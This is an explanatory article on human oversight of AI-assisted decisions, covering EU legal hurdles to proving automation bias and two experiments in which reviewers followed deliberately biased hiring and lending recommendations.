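If the woman sued, she would find it hard to prove automation bias, because the caseworker might have read the letter and thought it was forged. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough to establish a psychological bias, and that repeating an office's work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the office told its reviewers and how long each decision took.

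In the Berlin experiments, the time students spent on the readings was a better sign of careful checking than the log of what they had opened.

A court may also be unable to say what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a hiring system treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and fails the test. Interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal. The employer might reasonably consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind a court to the provider's 80 per cent threshold.

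A regulator could collect better evidence than a claimant by planting wrong recommendations in test files and giving other caseworkers the same files without recommendations. If 40 per cent made the error with the recommendation and 20 per cent without it, about 80 decisions in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing might be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system. They propose instead that the Act's technical standards refer to current research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies.

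### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

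About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians, but this effect is less clear because professionals without AI already favoured Germans.

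The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This aversion did not protect women, however, because a weak influence is enough to change which group comes out ahead if it always pushes in the same direction.

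The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build them (about 91 per cent against 85 per cent). Its advice could therefore be profitable but discriminatory, and a reviewer who checked only for accuracy would have had little reason to reject it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

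### When reviewers mirror the AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reported a much stronger influence in a University of Washington experiment. The 528 American participants, who were not selected for hiring experience, had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers excluded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore chose both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other.

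Participants first chose candidates without AI, then saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderately biased recommendations favoured one group about three-quarters of the time. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white candidates than others, across 1,526 trials.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
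|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the complete bias only slightly. Even a participant who followed the AI had to give one of the three places to the other group, so the 90 per cent figure means that each white candidate had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others about 55 per cent. With equal treatment, all four would have had a 75 per cent chance.

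Participants who thought poorly of the AI's recommendations did not reliably resist them. When the AI always favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor still became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations seemed to make less stereotypical choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

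These participants had less reason to resist the AI's recommendations than the European professionals. Nobody had warned them about bias, and the researchers had matched the four qualified résumés for quality, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. By the definition used here, many of their choices were not errors of commission, because nothing in the résumés showed that a recommendation was wrong. Neither experiment compared the AI's advice with the same advice from a person, so a biased colleague might have had as much influence.

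Case-by-case review can also miss discrimination that is visible only when someone compares many recommendations. Because the résumés were matched, a recommendation to interview two white candidates can look sensible on its own. Each participant saw only one set from the completely biased AI. A careful reviewer in an office could likewise approve a hundred defensible recommendations without noticing a discriminatory pattern.

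The Joint Research Centre's policy report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together. Monitoring outcomes by race requires data that EU law normally restricts. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias when strictly necessary, but does not require them to check for it.
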